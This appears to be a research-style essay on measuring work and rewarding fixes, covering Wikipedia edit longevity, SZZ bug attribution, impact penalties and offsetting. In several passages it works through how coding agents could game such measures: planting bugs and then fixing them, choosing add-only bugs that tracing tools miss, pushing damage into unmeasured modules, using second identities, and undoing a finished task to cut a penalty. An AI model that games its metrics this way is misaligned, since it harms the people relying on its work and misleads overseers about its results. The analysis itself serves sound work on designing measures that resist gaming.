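
| | Centre A | Centre B |
|---|---|---|
| In work after training | 85 | 50 |
| Would have found work without training | 80 | 30 |
| In work because of training | 5 | 20 |

Nobody had a job at the start, so the change from the starting point is 85 for Centre A and 50 for Centre B. But Centre B helped four times as many people, because Centre A mostly enrolled people who didn't need it.

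Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, the US government set targets for local training centres based on how many trainees had jobs, and at what wages, soon after leaving the programme. Centres that did well could earn extra money. A large experiment randomly assigned applicants to the programme or to a control group, which showed what would have happened without the programme. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (2002), by James Heckman, Carolyn Heinrich and Jeffrey Smith, compared the short-term outcomes used as targets with the experiment's results. Those outcomes were only weakly related to the programme's long-term effect on trainees, and sometimes the relationship was negative.

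A control group is much easier to set up for software than for people, because no one has to turn applicants away. A company can copy a project, let an agent work on one copy, and then set the same new task on both.

### How long to wait: edits that last

Wikipedia keeps every version of every article, which makes it a good place to study how long work lasts. Its best-known gross measure is the number of edits a person has made. *A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia* (Adler and de Alfaro, 2007) proposed *edit longevity*, which credits an edit to the extent that later editors keep it and deducts credit if they undo it.

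Their method uses the edit distance d between two versions, which is roughly the number of words someone would have to insert, delete or move to turn one into the other. A replaced word counts as half. Call the version before the edit "before", the version it produced "after", and a version that someone else saved afterwards "later". The edit's longevity, judged from that later version, is

[d(before, later) − d(after, later)] / d(before, after).

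The numerator is how much closer the edit brought the article to its later form, and the denominator is the size of the edit. If an editor adds a 100-word paragraph, the formula gives the following results.

| What the next editor does | d(before, later) | d(after, later) | Longevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the paragraph | 100 | 0 | +1 |
| Rewrites every word at the same length | 100 | 50 | +0.5 |
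| Deletes 40 words | 60 | 40 | +0.2 |
| Deletes the paragraph | 0 | 100 | −1 |

Adler and de Alfaro intended this result for a complete rewrite, because someone who writes a clumsy first draft has still helped. They wanted to take away credit only when an editor rolls the article back.

Edit longevity is the average over the next three versions. Before calculating it, Adler and de Alfaro merge consecutive versions by the same person, so an editor who adds a paragraph, deletes it and adds it again gets credit for one paragraph. Total edit longevity is the sum over a person's edits. *Measuring Contributions to the Wikipedia* (2008) recommends this total over counts of edits or words, which people can manipulate, and reports that the totals of spammers and vandals quickly become negative.

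To test the idea, Adler and de Alfaro computed a reputation for each author from earlier edits and used it to predict whether later edits would last. On the French Wikipedia, other editors soon undid 5.7% of all edits by registered users, but 23.9% of those by users with a low reputation. A count of past edits predicted this less well, though not by much. That comparison used old data from people who had no reason to inflate either number. Adler and de Alfaro expected that if Wikipedia granted privileges based on edit counts, people would split their contributions into many small edits or make pointless ones. The count would then presumably be a much worse predictor.

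Reverts can also mislead in the other direction, by making useful work look like waste. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) studied bots, the programs that do routine editing on Wikipedia. Between 2001 and 2010, each bot on the English edition reverted other bots 105 times on average, while human editors reverted one another about three times each. Some pairs of bots reverted each other for years, which the researchers described as conflict.

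Their own data suggest a more ordinary explanation for part of it. Bots edit far more than people do, and a smaller share of their edits are reverts. Most of the disputed edits came from bots that maintained links between language editions with slightly different naming rules. In a reply later in 2017, Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker examined what the bots had been doing and concluded that the great majority of these reverts were routine, productive work rather than conflict. For example, if someone renames an article and later changes the name back, a bot that updates links will have to undo edits that were right when another bot made them.

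Geiger and Halfaker have the stronger case, because a count of reverts can't show why an edit was undone. Their reply also reveals a weakness in edit longevity as a metric, since the first bot would lose credit for an edit that was correct when it was made.

### Who is responsible: from a repair back to its cause

To subtract losses from the right agent's score, we have to know which agent caused them. The standard method for bugs is SZZ, introduced in *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?* (Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, 2005). It starts from a repair and works backwards through the project's history.

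SZZ first finds commits that fixed bugs by looking for bug numbers in commit messages and checking them against the bug database. It then lists the lines each fix changed or deleted, and looks up which earlier commit last touched each of those lines. Finally, it discards commits made after the bug was reported, unless there is other evidence against them, since they can't have caused a fault that someone had already noticed.

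In the paper's example, a user reported bug 42233 on 3 April 2003, and a later fix changed lines 20 and 40 of a file and deleted line 60. The last changes to those lines were made on 12 February, 23 May and 10 June. Only the February change came before the report, so SZZ attributes the bug to that commit, which had added a line that divides by zero.

Śliwerski and colleagues applied the method to two large open-source projects. In Eclipse, 23.7% of fixes led to a later fix, compared with 8.1% of other changes. In Mozilla, the figures were 45.2% and 38.1%.

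SZZ makes many mistakes, starting with its first step, which is to identify bug fixes. *Issues with SZZ* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2019) found that only about half the commits SZZ identified as bug fixes in 38 Apache projects actually fixed bugs, partly because people file requests for improvements as bugs. SZZ also missed about a fifth of the real fixes.

Linux provides the best test of the later steps, because its developers have recorded since 2013 which commit caused each bug they fix. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) tested six versions of SZZ on 76,046 pairs of bug-causing commits and their fixes. Precision (the share of commits SZZ identified that had caused the bug) and recall (the share of bug-causing commits it identified) were both between 0.40 and 0.60. In more than 13% of cases, the bug-causing commit and the fix had no file in common.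 For instance, one commit changed a constant that several files used but didn't update one of those files.

About 17% of the fixes were untraceable, typically because they only added lines. If a programmer forgets to check a password and someone later adds the check, the fix deletes nothing, so SZZ has no old line to trace. *SZZBench* (Higo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine configurations of SZZ tools on artificial project histories. In the 14 histories where the fix only added code, none of the nine identified a commit as the source of the bug. PyDriller, a popular tool, was right in 161 of the 279 histories, while always choosing the second commit was right in 160.

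Language models have made identifying bug-introducing commits much more accurate. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (Risse and Böhme, 2026) measured F1, an average of precision and recall, on a sample of the Linux data. The 2005 method scored 0.54, the best method from 2025 scored 0.64, and an agent that searched the history of the affected files scored 0.81. The agent turned each fix into short search phrases and looked for earlier changes that matched them, so it could also handle fixes that only added code.

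Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, gave Claude Code the whole repository and no instructions on how to search for each bug's origin. It usually read the list of commit messages first. On 79 Java bugs it scored 0.771, but some of its apparent errors came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the test data, and it scored 0.938 after the researchers rebuilt the data. The developers had stated in writing where these bugs came from, so the bugs may be easier to trace than most.

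### Three agents, three rankings

Suppose a company assigns each of three coding agents one module of a program to maintain for a month. Agent A works carefully in a module that many other people also change. Agent B plants bugs in its module and then fixes them. Agent C makes quick repairs that keep its own module tidy but break other modules.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
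| Bugs fixed | 10 | 30 | 14 |
| New bugs in its own module, from any cause | 12 | 24 | 4 |
| Bugs it caused in its own module | 1 | 24 | 2 |
| Bugs it caused in other modules | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| **Gross count** (bugs fixed) | 10 | **30** | 14 |
| **Net count** (fixed, minus new bugs in its module) | −2 | 6 | **10** |
| **Net count with attribution** (fixed, minus bugs it caused) | **9** | 6 | 2 |

Each measure puts a different agent first. The gross count favours the agent that plants bugs. The net count favours Agent C, because its damage appears in other modules, and it ranks Agent A last for bugs that other people caused. Only the count with attribution puts the careful agent first. (Agent B still earns 6 points, because it also fixed six real bugs.)

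This ranking assumes that the company knows who caused every bug. If its tracing method finds 60% of them and never attributes a bug to the wrong agent, the expected scores are 9.4 for Agent A, 15.6 for Agent B and 6.8 for Agent C, so planting bugs gives the highest score again. Agent A comes first only if the method finds more than 87% of the bugs. The first agent that Risse and Böhme built had a recall of 0.76 on the Linux data, which would not be enough.

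As with Becker's penalties, a larger deduction can make up for a low chance of being caught. If the company traces 60% of the bugs, deducting 1.67 points for each traced bug brings the average deduction back to one point per bug, and Agent B's expected score falls to 6 again. But each false accusation then also takes away 1.67 points, and with the precision Lyu and colleagues measured, about half of all accusations would be false.

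A larger penalty also fails if Agent B can choose bugs that the method never finds. With any of the SZZ tools that Higo and colleagues tested, Agent B could leave out a necessary check and add it later. Because the fix would only add lines, the tool would not trace the bug to anyone, and Agent B would keep all 30 points.

### Gaming the baseline and the window

An agent can raise its net score by making the baseline worse instead of improving anything. The SCoRe training method had this weakness because a model could spoil its own first answer, and some HFC-23 factories produced more during the years that set their baselines. A programmer could do the same by filing 20 trivial bug reports the day before the count begins and closing them the day after. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by starting from a version of the project finished before the agent arrived. A company can likewise set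 its baseline at a date before anyone knew about the scheme.

An agent can also game a net measure by delaying the damage until the measurement window has closed. Adler and de Alfaro looked only at the next three versions of an article, and said that this was adequate because they were studying old edits by people who couldn't have known about the limit. *Robust Content-Driven Reputation* (Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Pye, 2008) describes how someone who did know could make a worthless edit and then use several fake accounts to build on it. By the time a real editor removes the edit, the window has closed and the person keeps the credit.

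For a live site, Adler and de Alfaro recommended replacing the fixed limit with weights that gradually decrease. Suppose each later version counts for 80% as much as the one before, and fake accounts protect a worthless edit for three versions before someone removes it for good. With a three-version window, the edit's longevity is +1. With decreasing weights, the first three versions carry 49% of the total weight and the rest carry 51%, so its longevity is about −0.02. The fake accounts could still raise the score by protecting the edit for longer, and after ten versions it would be about +0.79.

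Decreasing weights also delay the final result, which can be a problem when the measure determines pay. An employer who waits a year to see which repairs last has to pay people something in the meantime, and some will have left by the end of the year.

### Moving the damage

The easiest way for an agent to keep damage out of its score is to do it where nobody measures. Agent C did this by breaking other modules. An agent can also pass every test with code that is hard to change later. When Chen and colleagues compared solved tasks with the human versions, 15 of the 20 models did better on a score for surface style, such as line length and naming, but all 20 did worse on a maintainability index that accounts for code complexity. Neither score affected the models' benchmark results, so this isn't evidence of gaming, but a company that paid for style would have rewarded code that scored worse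 on maintainability.

A person can also avoid the penalty for damage by using a second account. In the attack Chatterjee and colleagues call *delete-restore*, one person controls two Wikipedia accounts. The first deletes a 1,000-word article, and the second restores it. Restoring a vandalised page is useful work, and later editors will keep the text, so the second account gets full credit for a 1,000-word edit. The first account loses credit, but the person can abandon it and open another. The two edits cancel when added together, so the net measure fails only because it treats the two accounts as different people.

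An agent can game a net measure by using a second identity to do the damage that the first gets credit for repairing. Because anyone can open a new Wikipedia account, Adler and de Alfaro had to start newcomers near the lowest possible reputation. If newcomers had started any higher, vandals would have registered again to restore their reputation. As a result, an honest beginner looks the same as a known vandal.

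To address this, Chatterjee and colleagues compare each edit with an earlier version and a later one, and an edit can't raise its editor's reputation above that of either version's author. Suppose the restoring account has a reputation of 5, the deleting account 0 and the next honest editor 9, and the restoration would normally add 3 points. The limit is 0, the lower of the other two reputations, so the restoring account stays at 5. The method also compares the restored article with the version from before the deletion, and by that comparison the restoration brought the article no closer to its later form.

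If this rule applied from the start, nobody could gain reputation, because all accounts begin with none and nobody could vouch for anyone else. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore let an edit earn unlimited credit once it has lasted for some time without a negative judgement. On 100,000 articles from the French Wikipedia, their protected versions predicted what happened to later edits as well as the original did.

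SZZ has a similar weakness because it attributes a bug to whoever last changed the line. If Agent B plants a bug and another agent then tidies the spacing on that line, the basic method attributes the bug to the second agent. Some versions ignore formatting changes, but an agent could get round them by having someone rename a variable on the line.

### Avoiding risky repairs

An agent that loses points for the bugs it causes can protect its score by refusing difficult work. In Eclipse, about one fix in four led to another fix. If a fix earns one point and each new bug loses one, the average fix in Eclipse is worth about 0.76 points. But a repair in a fragile part of the program might cause two new bugs half the time. The expected value of that repair is zero, or negative once effort is counted, even if the bug it would remove is deleting customers' data.

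Training centres could protect their results by enrolling people likely to find work anyway, as Centre A did. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith found that American centres responded to their targets, but the overall gains or losses in efficiency from selecting such applicants were small. Similar selection could have a larger effect on a software project, since a single neglected bug can do more harm than all the others together.

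Weighting each bug by the harm it does would make the dangerous repair worth attempting. If the data-deleting bug is worth ten points instead of one, the same repair has an expected value of nine. Someone other than the agent has to set the weights, because otherwise the agent can call its easiest repairs the most urgent. A company could also assign the repairs itself, so an agent can't improve its score by choosing only the safe ones.

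## Penalties on impact and whether they stop self-created work

A net measure subtracts damage only where someone has decided to count it, so an agent can still break things elsewhere. An impact penalty covers more ground. It charges the agent for changing the world at all, and relies on the task reward to pay for the changes the designer wants. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this total at each step:

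r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁).

Here r is the ordinary reward for action a in state s, s′ is the baseline state, d is the deviation of the actual state from the baseline, and β sets the size of the penalty.

Two of their examples show how large β should be. An agent crossing a room can save a little time by walking through a vase, so the penalty for breaking the vase should be larger than the reward for the time saved. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, so the penalty for breaking them should be smaller than the reward for the omelette.

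### Three baselines

The *starting-state* baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing. The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its last action. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove the incentive for offsetting.

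Suppose a robot cleans the kitchen at ten, a child drops a biscuit in the hall at eleven, and the robot cleans the bathroom at noon. The penalty at noon covers all three changes with the starting-state baseline, the kitchen and the bathroom with the inaction baseline, and only the bathroom with the stepwise baseline.

Penalizing an agent for what other people do gives it a reason to interfere with them. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in Sushi, a small grid in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer who will eat it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so a penalty measured from the starting state can make the agent knock the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.

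They scaled the results so that 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is interference. An agent without a penalty scored 0.8. With the starting-state baseline, two of the three deviation measures brought the score down to 0. With either inaction baseline, the score was close to 1 for every measure.

The stepwise baseline has its own weaknesses. Putting a vase on a moving belt changes little at first, so the designer has to simulate what happens next with and without the action. The baseline also assumes that doing nothing is safe. If the agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing would cause a crash that spills the coffee anyway, so the agent is not penalized for spilling it.

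### Three measures of deviation

All three measures are based on what the agent can still do. Let R(x; y) be the *reachability* of state y from state x. If the fastest route takes N steps, R is γᵣᴺ, where γᵣ is a discount factor. If there is no route, R is 0. With γᵣ = 1, reachability is *undiscounted*, and R is 1 for every state the agent can eventually reach.

*Unreachability* measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline:

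d = 1 − R(s; s′).

*Relative reachability* is the average loss of reachability over all states x:

d = average of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

*Attainable utility* replaces states with a set of reward functions. If V(s) is the most reward the agent could still collect from state s under one of these functions, then

d = average of |V(s′) − V(s)|.

This measure counts gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues wanted this because an agent that disables its off switch gains options, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply to that.

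Krakovna and colleagues illustrate relative reachability with two vases that the agent can break but not mend. The four possible states are both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. The table uses undiscounted reachability and compares each result with a baseline in which both vases are intact. For attainable utility, it uses a single reward function that gives one point per step for each intact vase, with a discount factor of 0.9.

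| The agent breaks | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vase | 1 | 1/2 | 10 |
| Both vases | 1 | 3/4 | 20 |

Breaking one vase puts two of the four states out of reach, and breaking both puts three out of reach. The unreachability penalty is already at its maximum after the first vase breaks, so breaking the second adds nothing to it.

The Box grid tests for this flaw. A box blocks the way to the goal, and the shortest route pushes it permanently into a corner. A slightly longer route pushes it sideways, and the agent can push it back later. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting position, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. The unreachability penalty is therefore at its maximum for both routes, and the agent took the shortest one under every baseline, just as it did without a penalty. With relative reachability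 or attainable utility, it took the longer route under every baseline.

For each penalty and each grid, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that did best on a hidden score for safe behaviour. This favours the penalties, because a designer who had such a score could train the agent on it directly.

### A cycle that costs nothing

Undiscounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline was one of the combinations that did best across the test grids. It penalizes only irreversible change, so it doesn't penalize a robot for dumping dirt and cleaning it up again, since neither action is irreversible.

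Suppose the robot can always clean a square and always dirty it again. It can then get from the clean floor to the dirty one and back, so the same states are reachable from both. Every difference in the formula is zero, and so is the penalty, however large β is. The same argument covers any cycle that an agent can repeat at will, under all three baselines, as long as the baseline state is also on the cycle. Undiscounted unreachability is zero too, because the agent can always return to the baseline state.

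This result is derived from the definitions. Krakovna and colleagues did not run an agent on a dump-and-clean cycle, but in their Vase grid, the undiscounted measures that count only losses gave no penalty for a reversible move. The derivation assumes that a cycle leaves no permanent trace. If each cycle wore out the carpet a little, the agent could never return to some states, and the penalty would rise above zero.

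The Dump action even lowers the penalty for honest cleaning. In a world with one square and no way to dirty it, cleaning makes one of the two states unreachable, so it has a deviation of 1/2 under the stepwise baseline. Adding Dump reduces that to zero because the robot can make the square dirty again.

### How large the penalty has to be

A penalty that also charges for reversible change can stop the cycle. Suppose the robot earns w for each cleaning, and under the stepwise baseline both dumping and cleaning have a deviation of d. A lap earns w and costs 2βd, so it loses money when

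β > w/(2d).

Cleaning a square that was already dirty earns w and costs βd, so it still pays when

β < w/d.

Between these limits, the robot cleans real dirt and then stops. This is also a derivation, and it assumes that actions reduce reward only through the penalty, that the robot gets no reward for resting, and that its own discount factor is close enough to 1 to ignore over a lap.

Discounted relative reachability gives a value for d. On one square with γᵣ = 0.99, cleaning lowers the reachability of the dirty state from 1 to 0.99. It also makes the clean state easier to reach, but that gain doesn't count, so the average loss over the two states is 0.005. Dumping causes the same loss, with the two states swapped. With w = 1, β therefore has to be between 100 and 200.

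That range is easy to miss. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β, including 100 and 300 but nothing in between. At 100 the cycle breaks even, and at 300 the robot loses by cleaning anything. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, warn more generally that a designer who starts with a large penalty and lowers it in fixed steps can go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that is unsafe.

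If cleaning and dumping have different deviations, d₁ and d₂, the limits become w/(d₁ + d₂) and w/d₁. The last column below gives the most an honest cleaning can still earn once β is large enough to remove the cycle's profit.

| Deviation of cleaning | Deviation of dumping | Range of β that works | Honest pay left, out of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 100 to 200 | 0.50 |
| 0.005 | 0.0025 | 133 to 200 | 0.33 |
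| 0.005 | 0.0005 | 182 to 200 | 0.09 |
| 0.005 | 0 | none | 0 |

The range shrinks to nothing as the deviation caused by dumping approaches zero. Under discounted reachability, the faster the agent can repair damage, the smaller the measured damage is, and fast repair also gives the agent more incentive to repeat the cycle of damage and repair.

The penalty is even less effective against neglect, because doing nothing has a deviation of exactly zero under the stepwise baseline. A caretaker who ignores a dripping pipe and later earns a fee for repairing the ceiling is penalized only for the repair, just like a caretaker who had no warning of the leak. Any β large enough to make the repair unprofitable for the first caretaker also makes it unprofitable for the second, who did nothing wrong.

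Making these penalties large enough to stop the cycle also conflicts with the purpose for which researchers designed them. In the one-square world, an irreversible change has a deviation of 1/2, a hundred times that of a dump. With β = 2, the penalty is 1 point for an irreversible change but only 0.02 for a lap of the cycle. Raising β above 100 to stop the cycle makes the penalty for every irreversible change more than 50 points. The agent will then never make such a change, even one as minor as breaking an egg.

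Attainable utility has the same imbalance. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, proved that if an agent can get from each of two states to the other within k steps, their attainable values differ by at most

(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ),

for rewards between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, the limit for a change that takes one step to undo is 1, whereas a change that the agent can't undo can cost almost 100.

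### From five grids to SafeLife

The 2019 experiments by Turner and colleagues used five small grids, including a version of Box and one in which the agent could disable its off switch. Their full method, attainable utility with a stepwise baseline and simulated futures, gave the best outcome on all five. Relative reachability with an inaction baseline did so on three, and an agent without a penalty did so on two.

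The reward functions for the penalty were generated at random, and in Box as few as five were enough, so the designer doesn't have to list what the agent might break.

The penalty also had an upper limit in these experiments. Turner and colleagues scaled it so that ending the episode at the goal, which removes every other option, subtracted exactly the penalty weight from the agent's reward. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, so the agent never finished when the weight was above 1.

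SafeLife is a much harder test. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley built it on the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent walks around, creating and destroying cells, and a small disturbance can spread. They wrote in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) that relative reachability and attainable utility needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments.

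A year later, Turner and colleagues got a version to work using one reward function that the program derived from random exploration. The agent's task was to build grey patterns or remove red cells. The task reward ignored green cells, and disturbing them counted as a side effect. The table compares this agent with one trained with the same algorithm but no penalty.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty |
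|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Somewhat higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

These reductions are real but uneven, and Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same levels used for training. An agent with a simpler penalty, applied to every cell that differed from the starting state, often caused fewer side effects on the three tasks without random cells, but it also earned less reward. On the task with random cells, this agent wandered and usually earned nothing. When Turner and colleagues increased the weight of their own penalty far enough, their agent stopped moving.

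We can learn little from the results about self-created work. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of an episode with how they would have developed without the agent, so a pattern that the agent destroyed and rebuilt exactly would not raise the score. The penalty is also designed to be small for reversible actions. Turner and colleagues count it as an advantage that their agent could move crates around and put them back with little penalty, and a robot that dumps and cleans does much the same thing.

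### Penalties for language-model agents

Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted the attainable-utility penalty to language models in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They kept the penalty's form but replaced the reward functions with scores from several overseers, such as smaller models, and adjusted the weight as the agent made mistakes.

A more common approach is to penalize particular actions. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, trained a small open model on tasks in a real command line and deducted points for each destructive command, such as one that deletes files or drops a database. Harmful actions fell from 3.71 per episode to 0.66. Task success was 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. The model took about 13 productive actions per episode instead of 4, so it hadn't become passive.

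When Li and Shi trained models on a penalty with no reward for the outcome, success fell to zero in every run. The easiest way to avoid a penalty for actions is to do nothing, and a β that is too large causes the same problem.

A penalty on a specific action works well for the vacuum cleaner, because the owner can penalise dumping without penalising cleaning. But someone has to think of the action first, and a program has to recognise it, which is hard for a planted bug because it looks like any other edit. Li and Shi's full method also gives a credit when the agent meets a requirement, such as checking a precondition. That credit is a gross measure, so it is safe only if the agent can't create the same requirement again. One of their design rules is that the target of the credit must be hard to game.

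For code, the closest equivalent to an impact penalty is a penalty for unnecessary edits. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short programs, so they knew the smallest possible repair. In one program with a single faulty line, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, and its version passed the same tests as the one-line fix.

Their measure of excess is the size of the model's edit minus the size of the smallest repair, each as a share of the program. They then trained a model with 4 billion parameters on a reward of

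0.1 − excess

for a repair that passed the tests, and −0.2 for one that failed. A working repair with an excess above 0.3 therefore scored worse than a failure.

| Reward during training | Repairs that pass | Average excess |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the tests only | 73.5% | 0.189 |
| Passing, minus excess | 78.2% | 0.050 |

The penalty made the edits much smaller without making the model worse at repairs. It works better than a penalty on all changes because it exempts the required edit. But the designer has to know the smallest repair in advance, which was possible here only because Zhu and colleagues had planted the bugs. Asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible doesn't require knowing this, and it lowered the average excess of leading models from 0.195 to 0.131.

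Neither method would discourage an agent from planting bugs. If an agent broke a line and later restored it, the restoration would be the smallest possible repair and would earn the full reward.

When there is no known repair to compare against, the size of the change is an obvious but misleading substitute. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined 7,660 successful runs by 18 models. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer. But 61% of the edits that the task's tests didn't require were changes to test files, and another 13% were documentation. The added tests caught 68% of the bugs that Goel and colleagues planted in a sample of the patched programs, while the existing tests in the same files caught 46%. A penalty on lines changed would have discouraged agents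 from writing these useful tests.

Goel and colleagues reverted each block of a change in turn and reran the tests to find which code the task needed. By this check, 88.7% of the agents' code blocks were necessary, against 86.4% of the developers'. Under a stricter check, which also compared the program's behaviour with the developer's version, the agents' share was 4.5 points lower than the developers'. The two checks disagree about who writes less unnecessary code, and neither is evidence that agents write twice as much code as they need.

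Removing unneeded code automatically is harder than finding it. Goel and colleagues cut every block that was not needed to pass the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests, which removed two thirds of the unneeded code. But more than half of what they cut was needed, and 11% of the programs no longer solved the task.

All of these measures of code cover only the finished change, so they miss anything an agent did and undid along the way. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) examines every step instead. It gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, each with a list of the changes that the user had authorised. The model made a change that wasn't on the list in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal. Many of these unauthorised changes came from ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question first. Without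 those tasks, the share among successful runs was 4.1%.

This kind of check can catch a cycle. If a user authorises an agent to close a ticket, reopening it is a violation even if the agent closes it again. But the check needs a list of permissions for every task, which takes much more work than choosing a value for β. An agent with broad permission to edit a program could also still plant a bug in it.

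None of these experiments rewarded an agent for each repair while letting it cause the damage, so they don't test whether a penalty would stop self-created work. A fairly simple experiment could test this by rewarding an agent for each bug it fixes, varying the penalty, and counting the bugs it introduces.

### A tax on every cleaning

An impact penalty doesn't fix a gross reward. When the deviations are equal, it subtracts βd for each action, and a penalty large enough to stop the cycle also removes more than half the reward for each honest cleaning. On the floor with ten dirty squares, a penalty of 0.6 points per action lowers the cycling robot's score from 55 to −5 and the honest robot's from 10 to 4. If the effort of cleaning a square outweighs the remaining 0.4 points, the honest robot stops working too.

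The penalty takes away so much reward because it ignores whether a change is good or bad. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant that is penalized for the mass of its waste, and so may choose a process that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen. A net measure penalizes only dirtying a square, so the honest robot, which never does this, keeps all its reward.

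The penalty is more useful when added to a net measure. Any positive penalty then makes cycling worse than resting, so β can be small enough to barely reduce the reward for cleaning dirt the robot didn't make. The same small β can still protect a vase that the net measure doesn't count, because breaking the vase is irreversible and produces far more deviation than cleaning a square. However, the deviation measure must also penalize reversible changes. Undiscounted relative reachability doesn't, so it would protect the vase but leave the robot indifferent between resting and cycling.

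## When an impact penalty makes an agent undo its task

Researchers have produced offsetting, in which an agent finishes its task and then reverses the result to reduce its impact penalty, in simple simulations. Some offsetting is useful, but the standard way of preventing the harmful kind also prevents the useful kind.

### A vase on a conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues tested for offsetting in Vase, a small grid in which a vase travels along a conveyor belt and breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. Moving carries no penalty, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The agent should take the vase off and then stay put.

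If the agent does nothing, the vase breaks. With the inaction baseline, an intact vase is therefore a deviation, and the agent loses points for it at every remaining step. Suppose it loses 1 point per step and has 18 steps left after the rescue. It keeps 32 of its 50 points if it stands still, but 47 if it puts the vase back and the vase breaks three steps later.

Making β smaller doesn't help. Since moving is free, the agent gains by putting the vase back even if the penalty is tiny.

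Krakovna and colleagues trained each agent with Q-learning for 9,000 episodes with decreasing random exploration, then for 1,000 with none, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. On a scale where 1 means the vase stays safe and 0 means the agent puts it back, an agent without a penalty scored 0.98. Every penalty with the starting-state or stepwise baseline also did well. With the inaction baseline, the result depended on how the penalty measured deviation.

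| Deviation measure, with the inaction baseline | Does the agent put the vase back? |
|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | Yes |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | No |
| Relative reachability, discounted | Yes |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | No |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, gains and losses | Yes |
| Attainable utility, discounted, losses only | Sometimes |
| Attainable utility, discounted, gains and losses | Yes |

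The two measures that reliably avoided offsetting ignore reversible changes. An agent that has rescued the vase can still put it back and let it break, so it hasn't lost access to any state. The rescue therefore incurs no penalty, and the agent has nothing to offset. A measure that also counts gains penalizes the rescue, because the agent can now reach states with an intact vase that it couldn't reach in the baseline world. Krakovna and colleagues hadn't expected the "sometimes" result and attributed it to training that hadn't fully converged.

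The starting-state baseline passes this test because the vase is intact at the start, so the agent would receive a penalty for letting it break. This baseline still led to interference in the Sushi grid.

Turner and colleagues isolated the effect of the baseline in a similar grid. With their full method, which uses a stepwise baseline, the agent left the rescued vase alone. When they changed only the baseline, from stepwise to inaction, the agent put the vase back, although it still behaved well in their other four grids. Both experiments used tiny worlds and gave the agents a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing. They are good evidence that the inaction baseline creates an incentive to undo the task, but weak evidence of how often an agent would act on that incentive in a less predictable setting.

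### Paying for a change only once

The stepwise baseline removes the incentive because the agent receives the penalty for the rescue in the same step as the 50 points. One step later, the baseline includes the rescued vase, so the agent receives no penalty for leaving it alone.

However, an agent can also avoid the penalty for harm that takes time to appear. Suppose it puts a vase on the belt, and the vase breaks two steps later. Right after the action, the vase is intact, as it would be if the agent had done nothing. When the vase breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step, so the agent never incurs a penalty for it.

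The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*, a simulation of what happens if the agent does nothing from a given state onward. The designer runs one from the state after the action and another from the baseline state, then compares them. In the table, 1 means the agent could still reach a state with an intact vase, and 0 means it couldn't.

| Steps after the action | 0 | 1 | 2 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
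| The agent put the vase on the belt | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The agent did nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Krakovna and colleagues average each row, giving the value k steps ahead a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, the first row averages

(1 − γ)(1 + γ) = 1 − γ² ≈ 0.02,

and the second averages 1. The action therefore causes a loss of 0.98 for this state, compared with 0 without rollouts. If the vase took 100 steps to break, the loss would be γ¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so slow harm costs the agent less than quick harm. Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single future step instead. This is easier to compute but misses anything that happens after that step.

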